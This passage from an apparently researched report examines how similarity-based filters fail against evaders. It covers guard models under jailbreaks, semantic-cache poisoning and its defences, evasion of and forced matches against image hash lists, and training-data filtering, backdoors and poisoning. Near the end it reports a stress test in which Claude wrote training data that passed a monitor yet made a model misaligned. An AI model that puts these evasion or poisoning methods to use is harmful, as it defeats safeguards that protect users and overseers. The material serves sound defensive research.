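On one embedding model, this largely restored the performance of three classifiers.

The bias also helps explain why thresholds do not transfer between models. For two texts drawn independently from the same collection, the expected cosine similarity is the squared length of μ. *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings* (Ren, Sun and Liang, 2025) reports lengths from 0.19 to 0.85, which correspond to average similarities of about 0.04 and 0.72 between unrelated texts. A threshold of 0.7 would be strict for the model at the low end of this range and nearly useless for the one at the high end. Anyone who applies the correction therefore has to set a new threshold.

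Ren and colleagues tested a variant that removes only the part of each embedding along μ. It improved classification in 29 of 38 models and made none clearly worse, although the team had chosen models to favour those with a large bias. In a closer comparison of five models, the gains were below one percentage point, and a stronger correction, which evened out the embeddings in every direction, hurt all five. These were ordinary benchmark tasks in which nobody was trying to evade a filter. Liang, Sun and colleagues tested evasion, but only with changes they had found before applying the correction. Neither result shows how well a corrected filter would perform against someone who adapts to it.

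### Guard models under altered inputs

Many services use guard models, which are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Their error rates show whether training a classifier removes the sensitivity to wording, but they are not evidence about the miss rate of a nearest-example filter, because a guard model keeps no list of reference items.

*Guarding the Meaning* reports how often natural paraphrases, which were not designed to evade detection, changed the verdicts of six guard models. Fewer than 1 percent of the texts that a model had confidently rated safe changed label, compared with 36 to 75 percent of those it had confidently rated unsafe. Round figures such as 50, 60 and 75 percent suggest that the unsafe group was small. Bassani and Sanchez (2025), in *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, tested deliberate changes on 15 guard models.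 They found that simple changes could evade most of the models, and that adding a single token succeeded 44.5 percent of the time on average.

Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*. They ran established attacks on seven language models and passed the prompts and answers through six safety filters. Nearly every attack was detectable by at least one filter, so they argue that earlier studies overestimated how well such attacks work in practice.

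Requiring that at least one filter catch an attack is a weak standard, because a filter that flags everything meets it. PromptGuard, one of the two filters that the team found most effective against attacks, also flagged all 417 harmless prompts in the study. These prompts were harder to classify than everyday traffic because they covered the same topics as the harmful ones, but the other filters flagged far fewer of them. On unaltered prompts, LlamaGuard caught 96 percent of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 6 percent of the harmless ones. OpenAI's o3, a general reasoning model from 2025, caught 99 percent and wrongly flagged 14 percent.

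The two filters differed more on the attacks. Depending on the attack and the target model, up to 48 percent of the altered prompts passed LlamaGuard's checks on both the prompt and the answer, compared with at most 9 percent for o3. But o3 took about 7 seconds and cost about one cent per conversation, while LlamaGuard took 0.03 seconds. Xin and colleagues note that most of the attacks were not designed to get past filters, so o3's low miss rate does not come from an adaptive test.

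### Semantic caches

The most thorough tests of embedding comparison against evaders concern semantic caches, which save computation by reusing stored answers for similar prompts. These caches compare embeddings the same way a nearest-example filter does, but an attacker tries to make a malicious entry look like another user's harmless question, so that this user receives the stored answer, whereas someone evading a filter tries to make a harmful prompt look unlike the listed ones.

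Zhang, Liu and colleagues measured how often an evader can make a shared cache return a planted answer. Their evader can send prompts to the cache and observe the answers and response times, but does not know the embedding model or the threshold. The team drew 50 harmless questions from a public dataset and wrote 4,185 malicious instructions. For each harmless question, they planted a malicious entry designed to collide with it, then submitted the question and recorded whether the cache returned the planted answer. It did so about 86 percent of the time, and never when there was no attack. The rate was 81 percent on Amazon's commercial caching service and 88 percent on Microsoft's.

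Keeping the embedding model secret gave limited protection. Between 50 and 87 percent of entries designed against one of four embedding models still collided when tested on another. Giving each user a separate cache stops attacks on other users, but it removes much of the saving, because users can no longer share answers.

The same study includes a lower bound on the share of hits that are wrong, where a hit means that the cache reuses a stored answer:

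P(wrong | hit) ≥ 1 − P(reuse is correct) / P(hit)

Suppose a stored answer would be correct for 30 percent of incoming prompts, but the cache returns it for 40 percent. Even if the hits include every prompt for which the answer is correct, at least 10 of every 40 hits are wrong. This minimum error rate results from a loose threshold and does not limit what an attacker can achieve. If the operator tightens the threshold until the cache returns the answer for only 30 percent of prompts, the minimum falls to zero, but an evader may still be able to cause collisions.

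Loose thresholds cause errors even when no one is trying to evade the check. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Validity*, replayed 63,796 real chatbot prompts through a cache with a cosine threshold of 0.90. In 84 percent of the hits, the two prompts were not equivalent according to the benchmark's own labels. The 0.90 threshold was probably loose because the team used an embedding model from the E5 family, and one E5 model had the largest shared bias in Ren and colleagues' five-model comparison.

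### Checking the answer as well as the prompt

Liang, Wang and colleagues designed LaCache to compare answers as well as prompts, because an evader has less control over an answer than over a prompt. When a new prompt matches a stored one, a small language model writes the first 20 tokens of a fresh answer. The cache returns the stored answer only if that answer's first 20 tokens are similar enough to the fresh ones. Across two language models and two embedding models, this check reduced the share of malicious entries that reached a user from 79–95 percent to 0–4 percent. The hit rate on harmless paraphrases fell from 95–100 percent to 85–93 percent.

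LaCache provably detects collisions with high probability if the malicious answer differs substantially in content from the genuine one and the difference already shows in the opening tokens. An evader can try to violate either condition. In one test, the stored answers began correctly and turned malicious only after the first 20 tokens, and 17 percent of the attempts succeeded.

The main adaptive tests look better for LaCache, but one of them is weak evidence. The team optimized prompts to pass both checks while still producing the malicious answer. None of the 200 key-collision prompts succeeded, and only 4 of 200 prompts of a second type did. However, only 13 of the key-collision prompts passed the ordinary similarity check, compared with about 80 percent before the team adapted the attack, so the adapted attack would have mostly failed without LaCache. The second test is more informative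 because 137 of its prompts passed the similarity check and LaCache stopped all but 4 of them.

LaCache adds between 50 and 109 milliseconds per query, depending on which model writes the opening tokens. The team estimates that a cache with this check saves 73 to 97 percent as much computation as one without it.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues' defence, from September 2026, needs no new answer. It relies on a pattern in the attacks they studied: a malicious entry combines a rewording of the target question with extra text that steers the answer. If the cache deletes the extra text, what remains should match the honest user's question more closely. For a stored prompt k and an incoming question q, the defence tries many shortened versions s of k and calculates the largest gain in similarity, where E gives the embedding of a text:

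gain = max over s of cos(E(s), E(q)) − cos(E(k), E(q))

Deleting a harmless phrase such as "please answer briefly" also produces a gain. The defence therefore also checks whether the deleted text accounts for the stored answer. This second check raises an alarm if removing the text makes the prompt less similar to the answer, or if the answer repeats words from the text that the new question lacks. The cache rejects a match only if both checks raise an alarm. On stored prompts with such harmless instructions, the second check reduced the false-alarm rate from 48–94 percent to 6–13 percent.

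The team compared several defences on about 2,400 malicious entries, setting each to reject about 5 percent of valid matches. The entries were of three types: questions reworded to steer the model towards a false answer, questions with a false answer attached, and the key collisions from the earlier study.

| Defence | Steered rewordings blocked | Attached answers blocked | Key collisions blocked | Added time per match |
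|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher similarity threshold | 24.0% | 37.2% | 95.5% | none |
| LaCache | 39.3% | 36.8% | 100% | 108.5 ms |
| Language model as judge | 72.3% | 69.5% | 100% | 4,440 ms |
| Deletion and answer checks | 82.0% | 95.6% | 98.2% | 0.02 ms |

A higher threshold stops most key collisions but misses most of the fluent entries. LaCache has the same difficulty, probably because a false answer to a factual question can be worded almost exactly like the true one, which violates LaCache's first assumption. Zhang, Yao and colleagues argue that any method that uses only the two prompts' embeddings is limited because it cannot recover information lost when the model compressed the text. A classifier they trained on those embeddings blocked 61.5 percent of the steered rewordings, while one trained only on measurements from the deletion and answer checks blocked 96.7 percent.

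The defence was also tested against five adaptive attacks. The most successful evader knew the victim's exact question and optimized against the deletion check, succeeding 58.7 percent of the time without the defence and 8.7 percent with it. Another evader searched for wordings that the deletion step would split badly. The defence blocked only 33 percent of those entries, but most of the rest no longer produced the false answer, so the success rate fell from 26.2 to 2.5 percent. These results are encouraging, but an evader can plant many entries in a shared cache. If each entry had an independent 8.7 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one of ten would work is about 60 percent.

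The checks take only 0.02 to 0.11 milliseconds per match because the cache embeds the shortened versions in advance. Each entry needs only 11 to 104 kilobytes of extra storage. On three sets of real prompts, the defence rejected 5.0 to 5.9 percent of valid matches.

A prompt filter cannot adopt either defence unchanged, because both use an honest user's question to establish what the stored answer should have been about. A service that receives a harmful prompt has only the evader's text. The service can still inspect the answer before sending it, as the most effective defence in Jaiswal and colleagues' tests did, but this requires running a second model on every reply.

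## Matching images against lists of known material

Filters for known illegal images have a narrower task than prompt filters. They check whether an upload is a copy of an image that investigators have already confirmed as child sexual abuse material. The best-known tools for this are Microsoft's PhotoDNA, Meta's PDQ and Apple's NeuralHash. All three are perceptual hashes, which produce similar short codes for images that look alike.

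### How the three hashes compare images

PDQ is the easiest to describe because its code is public. According to *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* (Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye, 2022), it turns the image grey, shrinks it to 64 by 64 pixels and rewrites it as a sum of wave patterns, from broad to fine. It keeps 256 of the broadest patterns and gives each a 1 if its weight is above the median and a 0 otherwise. With a typical cutoff, two images match if at most 30 of these 256 digits differ.

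NeuralHash first converts an image into an embedding of 128 numbers, using a neural network that Apple trained to give altered versions of the same image nearby embeddings. Each of the hash's 96 bits then records which side of a fixed plane the embedding lies on (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2022, *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*).

PhotoDNA, which Microsoft developed with the computer scientist Hany Farid in 2009, produces a 144-byte hash of an image. Software treats the bytes as a list of numbers and compares two images by calculating the distance between their lists. Microsoft has published neither the full algorithm nor the cutoff for a match, but leaked code lets outsiders compute PhotoDNA hashes. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026) used this code for their tests in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*.

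### Server or device, and what stays secret

PhotoDNA and PDQ normally run on a provider's servers, which only works if the provider can read the image. End-to-end encryption prevents that. Client-side scanning avoids the problem by checking the image on the user's device before it is encrypted. Under Apple's 2021 plan, a phone would have hashed each photo on its way to iCloud and compared it with an encrypted copy of the list. Apple could have decrypted the matching photos only after an account had enough of them, which its engineers put at about 30. Staff would then have reviewed them.

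A user who tries to evade a check on a server learns at most whether an upload went through, and each attempt may lead to a report. If the hash software runs on the user's own device, they can run it as often as they like without anyone noticing. Someone who extracts the neural network can also calculate how each pixel affects the hash. Secrecy gave NeuralHash little protection, since Struppek and colleagues extracted it from a Mac.

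Anyone who has the listed hashes can try to make harmless pictures match them, so Struppek and colleagues advise keeping the hashes secret. But users can't check what a secret list contains, and a government could add political images to it. The researchers therefore want an independent body to monitor the list.

### Leaving a match and entering one

These filters can miss a listed image or wrongly match a harmless one. An evader wants to cause a miss, while someone trying to frame another person or flood the reviewers wants a false match, which is usually harder to cause. With a PDQ cutoff of 30, a listed image stops matching once any 31 of the 256 bits in its hash change. The hash of an unrelated harmless image differs from a given listed hash in about 128 bits, so roughly 98 of those bits would have to change before it matched.

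Jain and colleagues studied only the first. They tested PDQ and four simpler hashes, but neither PhotoDNA nor NeuralHash. Their evader knew the cutoff and could hash any number of images, but did not need to know how the hash worked. In each of ten runs, they altered 1,000 photographs from a list of 100,000. They allowed slightly more visible change whenever an attempt stalled, with no fixed limit. More than 99.9 percent of the altered images no longer matched their originals, at cutoffs ranging from strict to very loose. Adding altered copies to the list would not have helped much, because repeated attempts on the same image produced hashes that were far apart.

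Struppek and colleagues tested both failures on 10,000 photographs, with full access to NeuralHash. They used the hashes of 20,580 dog pictures as a stand-in for the secret list. By altering the photographs, they made 90.8 percent of them exactly match a hash on the stand-in list. Their method penalized visible changes but set no limit on them, and some results had noticeable patches of color. The altered images averaged 0.96 on a measure of structural similarity, where 1 means identical.

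They also changed the hash of every photograph, but they counted a change of even one bit as a success. A one-bit change would defeat a filter that requires exact matches, but not one that tolerates small differences. More convincingly, they still succeeded every time when they required at least half of the bits to change, again with an average similarity of 0.96.

### Why a later study found the hashes robust

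Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, reached the opposite conclusion about PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash. They argue that earlier studies gave evaders unrealistic freedom. In their tests, the evader saw only the hash of each submitted image, could submit about 5,000 versions, and had to keep the average change per pixel below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. They tested 100 photographs and counted an evasion as successful if at least 30 percent of the hash bits changed.

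Their results are less reassuring than their conclusion. The best of their methods succeeded on 92 percent of the images for PhotoDNA, 28 percent for NeuralHash and 1 percent for PDQ. These rates also depend heavily on the 30 percent criterion, as their other results show:

| Share of bits that had to change | PhotoDNA | NeuralHash | PDQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 99% | 64% |
| 20% | 100% | 77% | 10% |
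| 30% | 92% | 28% | 1% |
| 40% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

A PDQ cutoff of 30 bits is about 12 percent of the hash, so a service using it should expect a rate closer to the top of the table than to the 1 percent that Madden and colleagues emphasize. The PhotoDNA column is harder to apply because services don't measure PhotoDNA distance by counting changed bits.

The disagreement over PDQ comes mostly from the number of attempts allowed. Jain and colleagues got 73 percent of images past PDQ at their loosest cutoff (90 bits, or about 35 percent of the hash), with an average change per pixel of no more than 0.1. Madden and colleagues got 1 percent past it under the same limit on visible change and a slightly easier criterion. But Jain and colleagues allowed up to about 8 million hash computations per image, about 1,600 times as many as Madden and colleagues did. The difference between Madden's and Struppek's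 results for NeuralHash has more to do with access, because an evader with full access to the network can work out which changes will help.

Neither budget fits every deployment. On a server, 5,000 attempts that each return a hash would be more than an evader could normally get, since a service doesn't usually reveal hashes. If the hashing runs on a device, or its code has leaked, nothing enforces such a limit. Madden and colleagues say that slow software restricted how many images and queries they could handle, so their budget partly reflects their own setup.

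Their evidence is stronger for forced matches. None of their attempts brought a harmless image within 10 percent of a chosen hash, for any of the three systems. They contrast this with *Squint Hard Enough* (Prokos, Fendley and colleagues, 2023), which forced PhotoDNA matches for 83 percent of images, but with about 2 million queries, nearly twice the visible change and a looser definition of a match. Forcing a match without inside access therefore seems difficult rather than impossible. It is much easier with access to the network, as Struppek's 90.8 percent success rate shows.

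### Matches that nobody arranged

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel looked for unaltered photographs that look different but match anyway, whereas all of these studies altered images on purpose. They hashed 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces and a comparison set of pictures without people. The comparison set produced no false matches. Among the faces, NeuralHash gave 12 pairs of visibly different photographs the same hash. If its 96 bits were random and independent, the first such pair should have appeared after about 280 trillion images, but it appeared after about 70,000. Faces share a layout, so many bits are nearly the same from one portrait to the next, and the hash behaves as if it had only about 31 bits. Heavy blurring raised the number of false matches to 270.

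Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel also found that NeuralHash missed many matches. The set contained at least 4,629 duplicates or near-duplicates, and for about two thirds of them, NeuralHash did not produce identical hashes. Apple's design also accepted close matches, which would have caught more of these duplicates but produced more false matches.

The PhotoDNA tests used distance cutoffs of 150 and 175, the range Steinebach (2023) recommended in *An Analysis of PhotoDNA*. At 150, PhotoDNA matched one pair of different faces and missed 24 percent of the duplicates. At 175, it matched 32 such pairs and missed 18 percent of the duplicates.

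The paper's "false positive rate" is the share of images that match any other image in the same set, so it grows with the set. For PhotoDNA at a cutoff of 175, it reaches a projected 16 percent in a set of 100 million images. A deployed filter compares uploads with a list, not with one another, so its false-alarm rate per upload depends on the length of the list rather than the number of users. The error rate per comparison is easier to apply to such a filter. The 202,599 faces form about 20.5 billion pairs, so PhotoDNA made one error in about 20 billion comparisons at a cutoff of 150 and one in 640 million at 175. Against a list of a million similar faces, that would be about one false match per 20,000 face photographs at 150 and one per 640 at 175.

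The European Commission has put PhotoDNA's false positive rate at no more than 1 in 50 billion. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel trace this figure to 2019 testimony in which Farid does not explain how he derived it. If the figure refers to comparisons, the result at 175 refutes it. The result at 150 does not, because even at that rate a test of this size would find at least one false pair about a third of the time. If the figure refers to images, as in the original requirement for the technology, both results contradict it by a wide margin, at least for faces.

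Apple claimed that the chance of wrongly flagging an account was less than one in a trillion per year. This claim relied on requiring many matches before flagging one, which helps a great deal if errors are independent. Against a list of a million similar faces, someone with 10,000 face photographs would have about six accidental NeuralHash matches, and the chance of reaching the threshold of 30 would be around one in a trillion. With 50,000 photographs, the expected number of matches would be about 29. Errors are also unlikely to be independent, because people photograph the same few faces repeatedly. The threshold also offers less protection against someone who deliberately sends the user 30 images made to match.

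Celebrity portraits do not represent family photographs or abuse images well, and the researchers had no access to real illegal material, so the exact rates they measured may not apply to those images. But Apple reproduced the NeuralHash results, and the PhotoDNA results hold for the version now in use. A match is no longer enough to presume that a user received an altered image, let alone an illegal one.

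### Scanning on devices in December 2026

Apple announced in December 2022 that it had cancelled its plan. NeuralHash remains on Apple devices, and Apple updated the Mac version around the end of 2023 without explaining what it is for. PhotoDNA is still widely used on servers.

In the European Union, client-side scanning looks unlikely to become law. A temporary regulation from July 2026 lets messaging services voluntarily search for abuse material until April 2028 but exempts end-to-end encrypted apps, Euronews reported in *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026). Negotiators have provisionally excluded encrypted content from the permanent law too, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), a digest by the anoni.net community. That could still change before the text is final.

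The remaining dispute is mostly about unencrypted messages. At least nine governments want providers to be able to search for new images and for adults grooming children, neither of which a list of known images can detect. Parliament wants searches only for known material, aimed at specific users and approved in advance. Searching fewer people would also produce fewer false matches. The Internet Watch Foundation, a child-protection organization, considers matching against known images effective and privacy-preserving, while nearly 600 scientists have urged the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning, according to Breyer (2026) in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*. The next negotiating session is due on December 8. On December 2, Reuter (2026) reported in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* that important points were still open.

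### What a match can justify

A match alone justifies steps that a service can quickly undo, like holding back an upload and sending it to a reviewer. It does not establish that the picture is illegal or that the account holder knew about it, so someone should look at the image before the service closes an account or reports a person to the police. A reviewer can recognize a harmless picture whether it matched by accident or by design. But review has drawbacks. Staff see private photographs, and Struppek and colleagues warn that forced matches sent to many devices could overwhelm reviewers. Review also can't catch misses, since nobody looks at images that the filter let through.

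Operators can reduce misses by loosening the threshold, but this leaves reviewers with extra flags to sort out. Jain and colleagues estimated how many images PDQ would wrongly flag on WhatsApp, using a list of 100,000 images and the 4.5 billion images that users shared each day in 2017. A cutoff of 30 would wrongly flag about 5 million images a day, while cutoffs of 70, 85 and 90 would wrongly flag about 7 million, 135 million and 1.6 billion. Some of the 5 million were probably real duplicates in the test data, since three other hashes gave almost the same number at their strictest settings.

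Even at the loosest setting, a cutoff of 90, PDQ flagged 23 percent of the altered images when the list held 500,000 images. Those were flagged only because they happened to resemble some other listed image. With a list of 100,000, the same cutoff flagged about 36 percent of harmless images, so a harmless photograph was more likely to be flagged than an illegal one altered to evade detection.

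## Removing hazardous documents and near-duplicates from training data

Image filters search for copies of particular pictures, but teams that prepare training data for language models filter for several purposes. They delete repeated text, remove documents about hazardous subjects, and try to catch data that a supplier planted to change the model's behaviour. They often run several filters over the same documents, and a filter that does one of these jobs well may be no help with the others.

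Deduplication saves computation and should keep the model from memorizing passages that it would otherwise see many times. It leaves one copy of everything, so a hazardous manual that appeared ten times in the raw data still appears once. A hazard filter must remove that copy, along with other documents that teach the same thing in different words. The filter has worked if the trained model lacks the knowledge and nobody can easily restore it. Data planted by an attacker may be neither repeated nor about anything hazardous. A filter against planted data has worked if the trained model behaves normally, including on prompts that its developers didn't think to test.

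### Deleting repeated text

Large pipelines usually combine several of the deduplication methods that Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) describe in *Mosaic Memory*. The simplest method deletes exact copies of whole documents or paragraphs. The team behind Dolma, an open training dataset, did this with a Bloom filter, a compact table that records which items have already appeared. It occasionally mistakes a new paragraph for a repeat, but it never misses an exact repeat.

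Developers usually use MinHash or similar shortcuts to find near-duplicate documents, as they did for GPT-3, Gopher and Pythia. Some also delete any run of at least 50 tokens that occurs elsewhere in the dataset. They find these runs with a suffix array, which lists every position in the dataset in alphabetical order of the text that follows it, so identical passages end up next to each other. The web datasets RefinedWeb and MADLAD-400 went through both steps. A third method, semantic deduplication, removes documents whose embeddings are too close together.

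Looking for near-duplicates by comparing whole documents misses passages that recur in otherwise different pages. Deleting repeated runs of text catches these passages unless small changes are scattered through them, but it can leave gaps in the middle of a document.

In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) measured how much near-duplicate text remains in SlimPajama, a dataset of 627 billion tokens. Its makers had already removed documents with a Jaccard similarity above 0.8 on 13-token runs, which deleted about half of the original data. Shilov's team picked 100 passages that each still occurred about 1,000 times, searched 5 percent of the dataset for altered copies, and extrapolated to the whole. On average, each passage had about 4,000 further copies within 14 edits (tokens inserted, deleted or replaced) and more than 20,000 within 50. Many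 came from templates, such as Wikipedia's articles on French communes, which are nearly identical except for the name and a few details.

The team estimated that deleting repeated 50-token runs would still have left about 2,500 altered copies per passage within 20 edits, and about 6,000 within 30. These passages are not typical, because the team deliberately chose ones with many exact copies, but more than 700,000 sequences in SlimPajama occur at least 1,000 times. Shilov and colleagues found that in The Pile, an older dataset, almost 30 percent of duplicated sequences also had at least one copy with no more than four tokens replaced.

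### How much an altered copy counts

Near-duplicates left in training data matter for privacy and copyright only if a model can memorize a passage from versions that differ slightly. To test this, Shilov and colleagues generated 100-token passages, inserted half of them into 100 public-domain books, and left out the other half for comparison. Each inserted passage appeared ten times, once in its original form and nine times with changes. The team then trained existing language models on the books for one pass. The main experiment used four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters: GPT-Neo, Gemma, Phi-2 and Llama 3.2.

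The team measured memorization by how well the model's output probabilities separated the original passages from passages it had never seen. They repeated the training with different numbers of exact copies to express the effect of an altered copy as a fraction, ρ, of the effect of an exact copy. If nine altered copies increase memorization as much as 5.4 exact copies would, ρ is 0.6.

Replacing 10 of the 100 tokens gave a ρ between 0.60 and 0.65, depending on the model. Replacing half of the tokens still left between 0.13 and 0.19. The team tried other kinds of change on GPT-Neo only:

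| Change to each copy | ρ |
|---|---|
| One random token inserted between blocks of 20 | 0.83 |
| Ten random tokens inserted between blocks of 20 | 0.70 |
| 10 tokens replaced with plausible alternatives | 0.65 |
| 10 tokens replaced at random | 0.54 |
| Blocks reordered so that 10% of token pairs swap order | 0.53 |
| 15 tokens replaced with plausible alternatives | 0.52 |
| 15 tokens replaced at random | 0.43 |
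| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| Paraphrase by Mistral 7B | 0.21 |
| Paraphrase by Llama 3 8B | 0.13 |

According to the study's summary, an altered copy can contribute up to 0.8 times as much to memorization as an exact copy. Imperial College London's *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (2026) reports that copies with 10 percent of their text modified keep 60 to 80 percent of the effect. That range covers passages at an edit distance of 10, including those with inserted tokens. Insertions weaken memorization less than replacements do, so 60 to 65 percent is the better figure for replaced words alone.

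These results explain why deduplication by shared runs protects privacy less than it seems to. Ten scattered replacements can break every 13-token run in a 100-token passage, but copies altered that much keep over half of their effect. Someone who wants a model to memorize a passage can exploit this. In the 2024 experiments by Shilov and colleagues, a test for whether the model had trained on a passage ranked a trained-on passage above an unseen one 87 percent of the time when four tokens were replaced in each copy. The figure was 90 percent with ten exact copies and 59 percent with a single copy.

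### Shared words matter more than shared meaning

The table also shows that memorization depended mainly on which tokens the copies shared. Plausible replacements preserve more of the meaning than random ones, but with 10 replacements they raised ρ only from 0.54 to 0.65. With 15 plausible replacements, ρ fell to 0.52. Passages with 15 random replacements, which badly distort the meaning, contributed more to memorization than any of the paraphrases.

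Paraphrases from models that reused more of the original wording also had a larger effect on memorization. On average, GPT-4o's paraphrases shared 29 four-token runs with the original, Mistral's shared 16 and Llama's shared 8. With only three paraphrasing models, this comparison can't rule out that meaning also contributed. Shilov and colleagues add that larger models trained from scratch might rely on meaning more than the small ones they tested.

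The finding supports comparing words rather than embeddings when deleting repeated text. The team suggests that stricter word-based deduplication might improve training efficiency more than semantic deduplication, though they did not test this. Edit distance would catch more altered copies than matching exact runs of text, but calculating it across a whole dataset takes a lot of compute, and a looser threshold also deletes more useful text.

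The same reasoning does not apply to hazardous subjects, because the experiments measured whether a model recognized a particular string of tokens, not whether it had learned a fact. A paraphrased laboratory protocol might do little to help a model recite the original but still teach it the procedure. So a developer who has removed every near-duplicate of a hazardous document can't assume the model never learned what the document said.

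### Filtering out a hazardous subject

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tested whether removing a subject from the training data prevents a model from learning it. They studied open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, so the developer can't rely on filtering prompts and answers. They targeted biology that serves as a proxy for knowledge about biological weapons, and tested the models' knowledge of it with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions that are related to such threats but harmless in themselves.

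Their pipeline screens documents with a blocklist and then a classifier, rather than comparing whole documents with a list of known copies. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on the target subject to produce a blocklist of about 6,000 terms. The pipeline keeps any document with fewer than two of these terms, which let through about 92 percent of a collection of more than 400 million documents without further checks. A small classifier then examines the flagged documents and removes those it scores as unsafe. A blocklist alone would flag harmless texts, such as public-health advice that mentions pathogens, so the team trained the classifier to tell dangerous uses of listed terms from harmless ones, using about 198,000 labelled documents that included ordinary biology texts.

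Running the classifier took about 0.83 percent as much computation as training a model. The full filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips.

The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The last 50 billion formed a separate stage with more high-quality and specialized text. For the "strong filter" model, they deleted every document the blocklist flagged, which was 8.4 percent of the documents in the main stage and 9.4 percent in the final one. The "weak filter" model had the same main stage, but in the final stage the classifier reviewed the flagged documents and cleared nearly half of them. Because the classifier affected only the last eleventh of one model's training data, the results mostly show the effect of a broad blocklist.

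Both filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. On WMDP-Bio questions that did not show the answer options, they scored no better than chance. They scored somewhat better with the options shown, possibly because a model can learn to eliminate poor answers without learning the subject.

### Resistance to further training

Someone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further on the missing subject. O'Brien and colleagues tried this with the documents they had built the blocklist from. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, usually fail within a few hundred steps. One of these, circuit breaking, disrupts a model's internal activity when it represents the unwanted knowledge. It quickly stopped working even when the team trained the models on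 unrelated Wikipedia text, though the same training had no effect on the filtered models' scores.

Ten thousand training steps is still a modest obstacle because, as O'Brien and colleagues point out, someone able to run 100 can almost certainly run many more. They expect suitable training data to be harder to get than computing power, because the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make and a truly dangerous collection might need rarer expertise.

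Filtering also can't stop a model from using information in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on scientific abstracts, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking made the models fail even with the abstract, but no combination of defences withstood further training together with a supplied abstract. A filtered model that can search the web may therefore still help with anything it can find there.

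Filtering training data seems better suited to limiting a model's knowledge than its behaviour. When other researchers removed toxic text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because a model needs no specialized facts to be rude or obey a harmful request, whereas precise scientific knowledge comes from a small set of documents.

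The experiments covered one subject and used multiple-choice tests and models far smaller than current open-weight ones such as Beam. More importantly for similarity checks, they tested what happens when people tamper with a finished model, but not when authors disguise documents to pass the filter.

A blocklist works well on ordinary scientific papers because scientists writing for colleagues have no reason to avoid the usual terms. Suppose the blocklist misses 2 percent of hazardous papers, and the classifier, which checks only the documents the blocklist flags, misses 5 percent of those it receives. The combined miss rate is then 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05, or about 7 percent. But if the blocklist misses 90 percent of an evader's documents, the combined miss rate is at least 90 percent, however good the classifier is. Developers could fix this by running the classifier on every document, but that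 would take much more compute.

A few disguised documents might not restore the missing knowledge, given how well the models resisted 300 million tokens of undisguised text. But the team added that text after the main training, whereas a data supplier's documents would be part of it, so the comparison is loose.

### Data planted to change behaviour

A data supplier may be able to change a model's behaviour without mentioning that behaviour in the data. Researchers in a program run by Anthropic trained a "student" model on number sequences generated by a "teacher" model that preferred owls, and the student acquired the same preference. The method can also pass on misalignment (harmful tendencies the developer did not intend) through data that appears completely benign. It works only when both models started from the same base model, so a supplier would have to know or guess which one the developer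 uses.

Data designed to pass a filter can also do harm. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, a stress test at Anthropic, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that Claude, given enough attempts, could write training data that passed a monitor similar to the company's own and still made a small research model misaligned. This was a demanding test of the monitor, because Claude could practise against it. The test shows that such data exists, but gives little evidence of how often an outsider without access to the monitor would succeed. The monitor was also only one of several defences that Anthropic uses.

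A supplier can need very few documents to poison a model. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Souly and colleagues (2025) in which about 250 poisoned documents created a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. This number was enough for models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, regardless of how much clean data they were trained on. In a collection of 400 million documents, 250 would be less than one in a million. Removing 99 percent of a supplier's poisoned documents therefore doesn't establish that a model is safe, although the supplier would have to submit about 25,000 to get 250 through.

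### Poison that works only in a mixture

Clarke and colleagues found a case in which clean data made poisoned data more effective. They told a language model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German, then had it continue number sequences for a user called Michael. The answers contained only numbers. A fresh copy of the model trained on 5,000 of these examples never replied in German, even to prompts that mentioned Michael. They then mixed those 5,000 examples with 100,000 number sequences that the ordinary model had written for other users. After training on the mixture, the model replied in German to 72 percent of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

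Extra training did not explain the result. When the model trained on the poisoned examples alone for as many steps as the mixture required, it still never replied in German. With twenty times as many poisoned examples and no clean ones, it replied in German at most 4 percent of the time. When the team kept the total at 30,000 examples, German replies peaked at 59 percent when 30 percent of the data was poisoned, and disappeared when the data was all clean or all poisoned.

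The effect also occurred without a teacher model. In one experiment, training on archaic bird names gave the model a nineteenth-century persona. In another, the poisoned examples showed a model gaming its grading criteria after a prompt that asked for this, and the trained model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions. The team also tested a small image classifier that learned to read digits with a white patch as 7. The figures below are for prompts or images that contained the trigger:

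| Behaviour | Poisoned data alone | With clean data |
|---|---|---|
| German replies, Qwen3-8B | 0% | 72.0% |
| German replies, Gemma 3 4B | 0% | 98.7% |
| Nineteenth-century persona, Qwen3-8B | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Misaligned answers, Qwen3-8B | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Other digits read as 7, image classifier | 9.8% | 60.5% |

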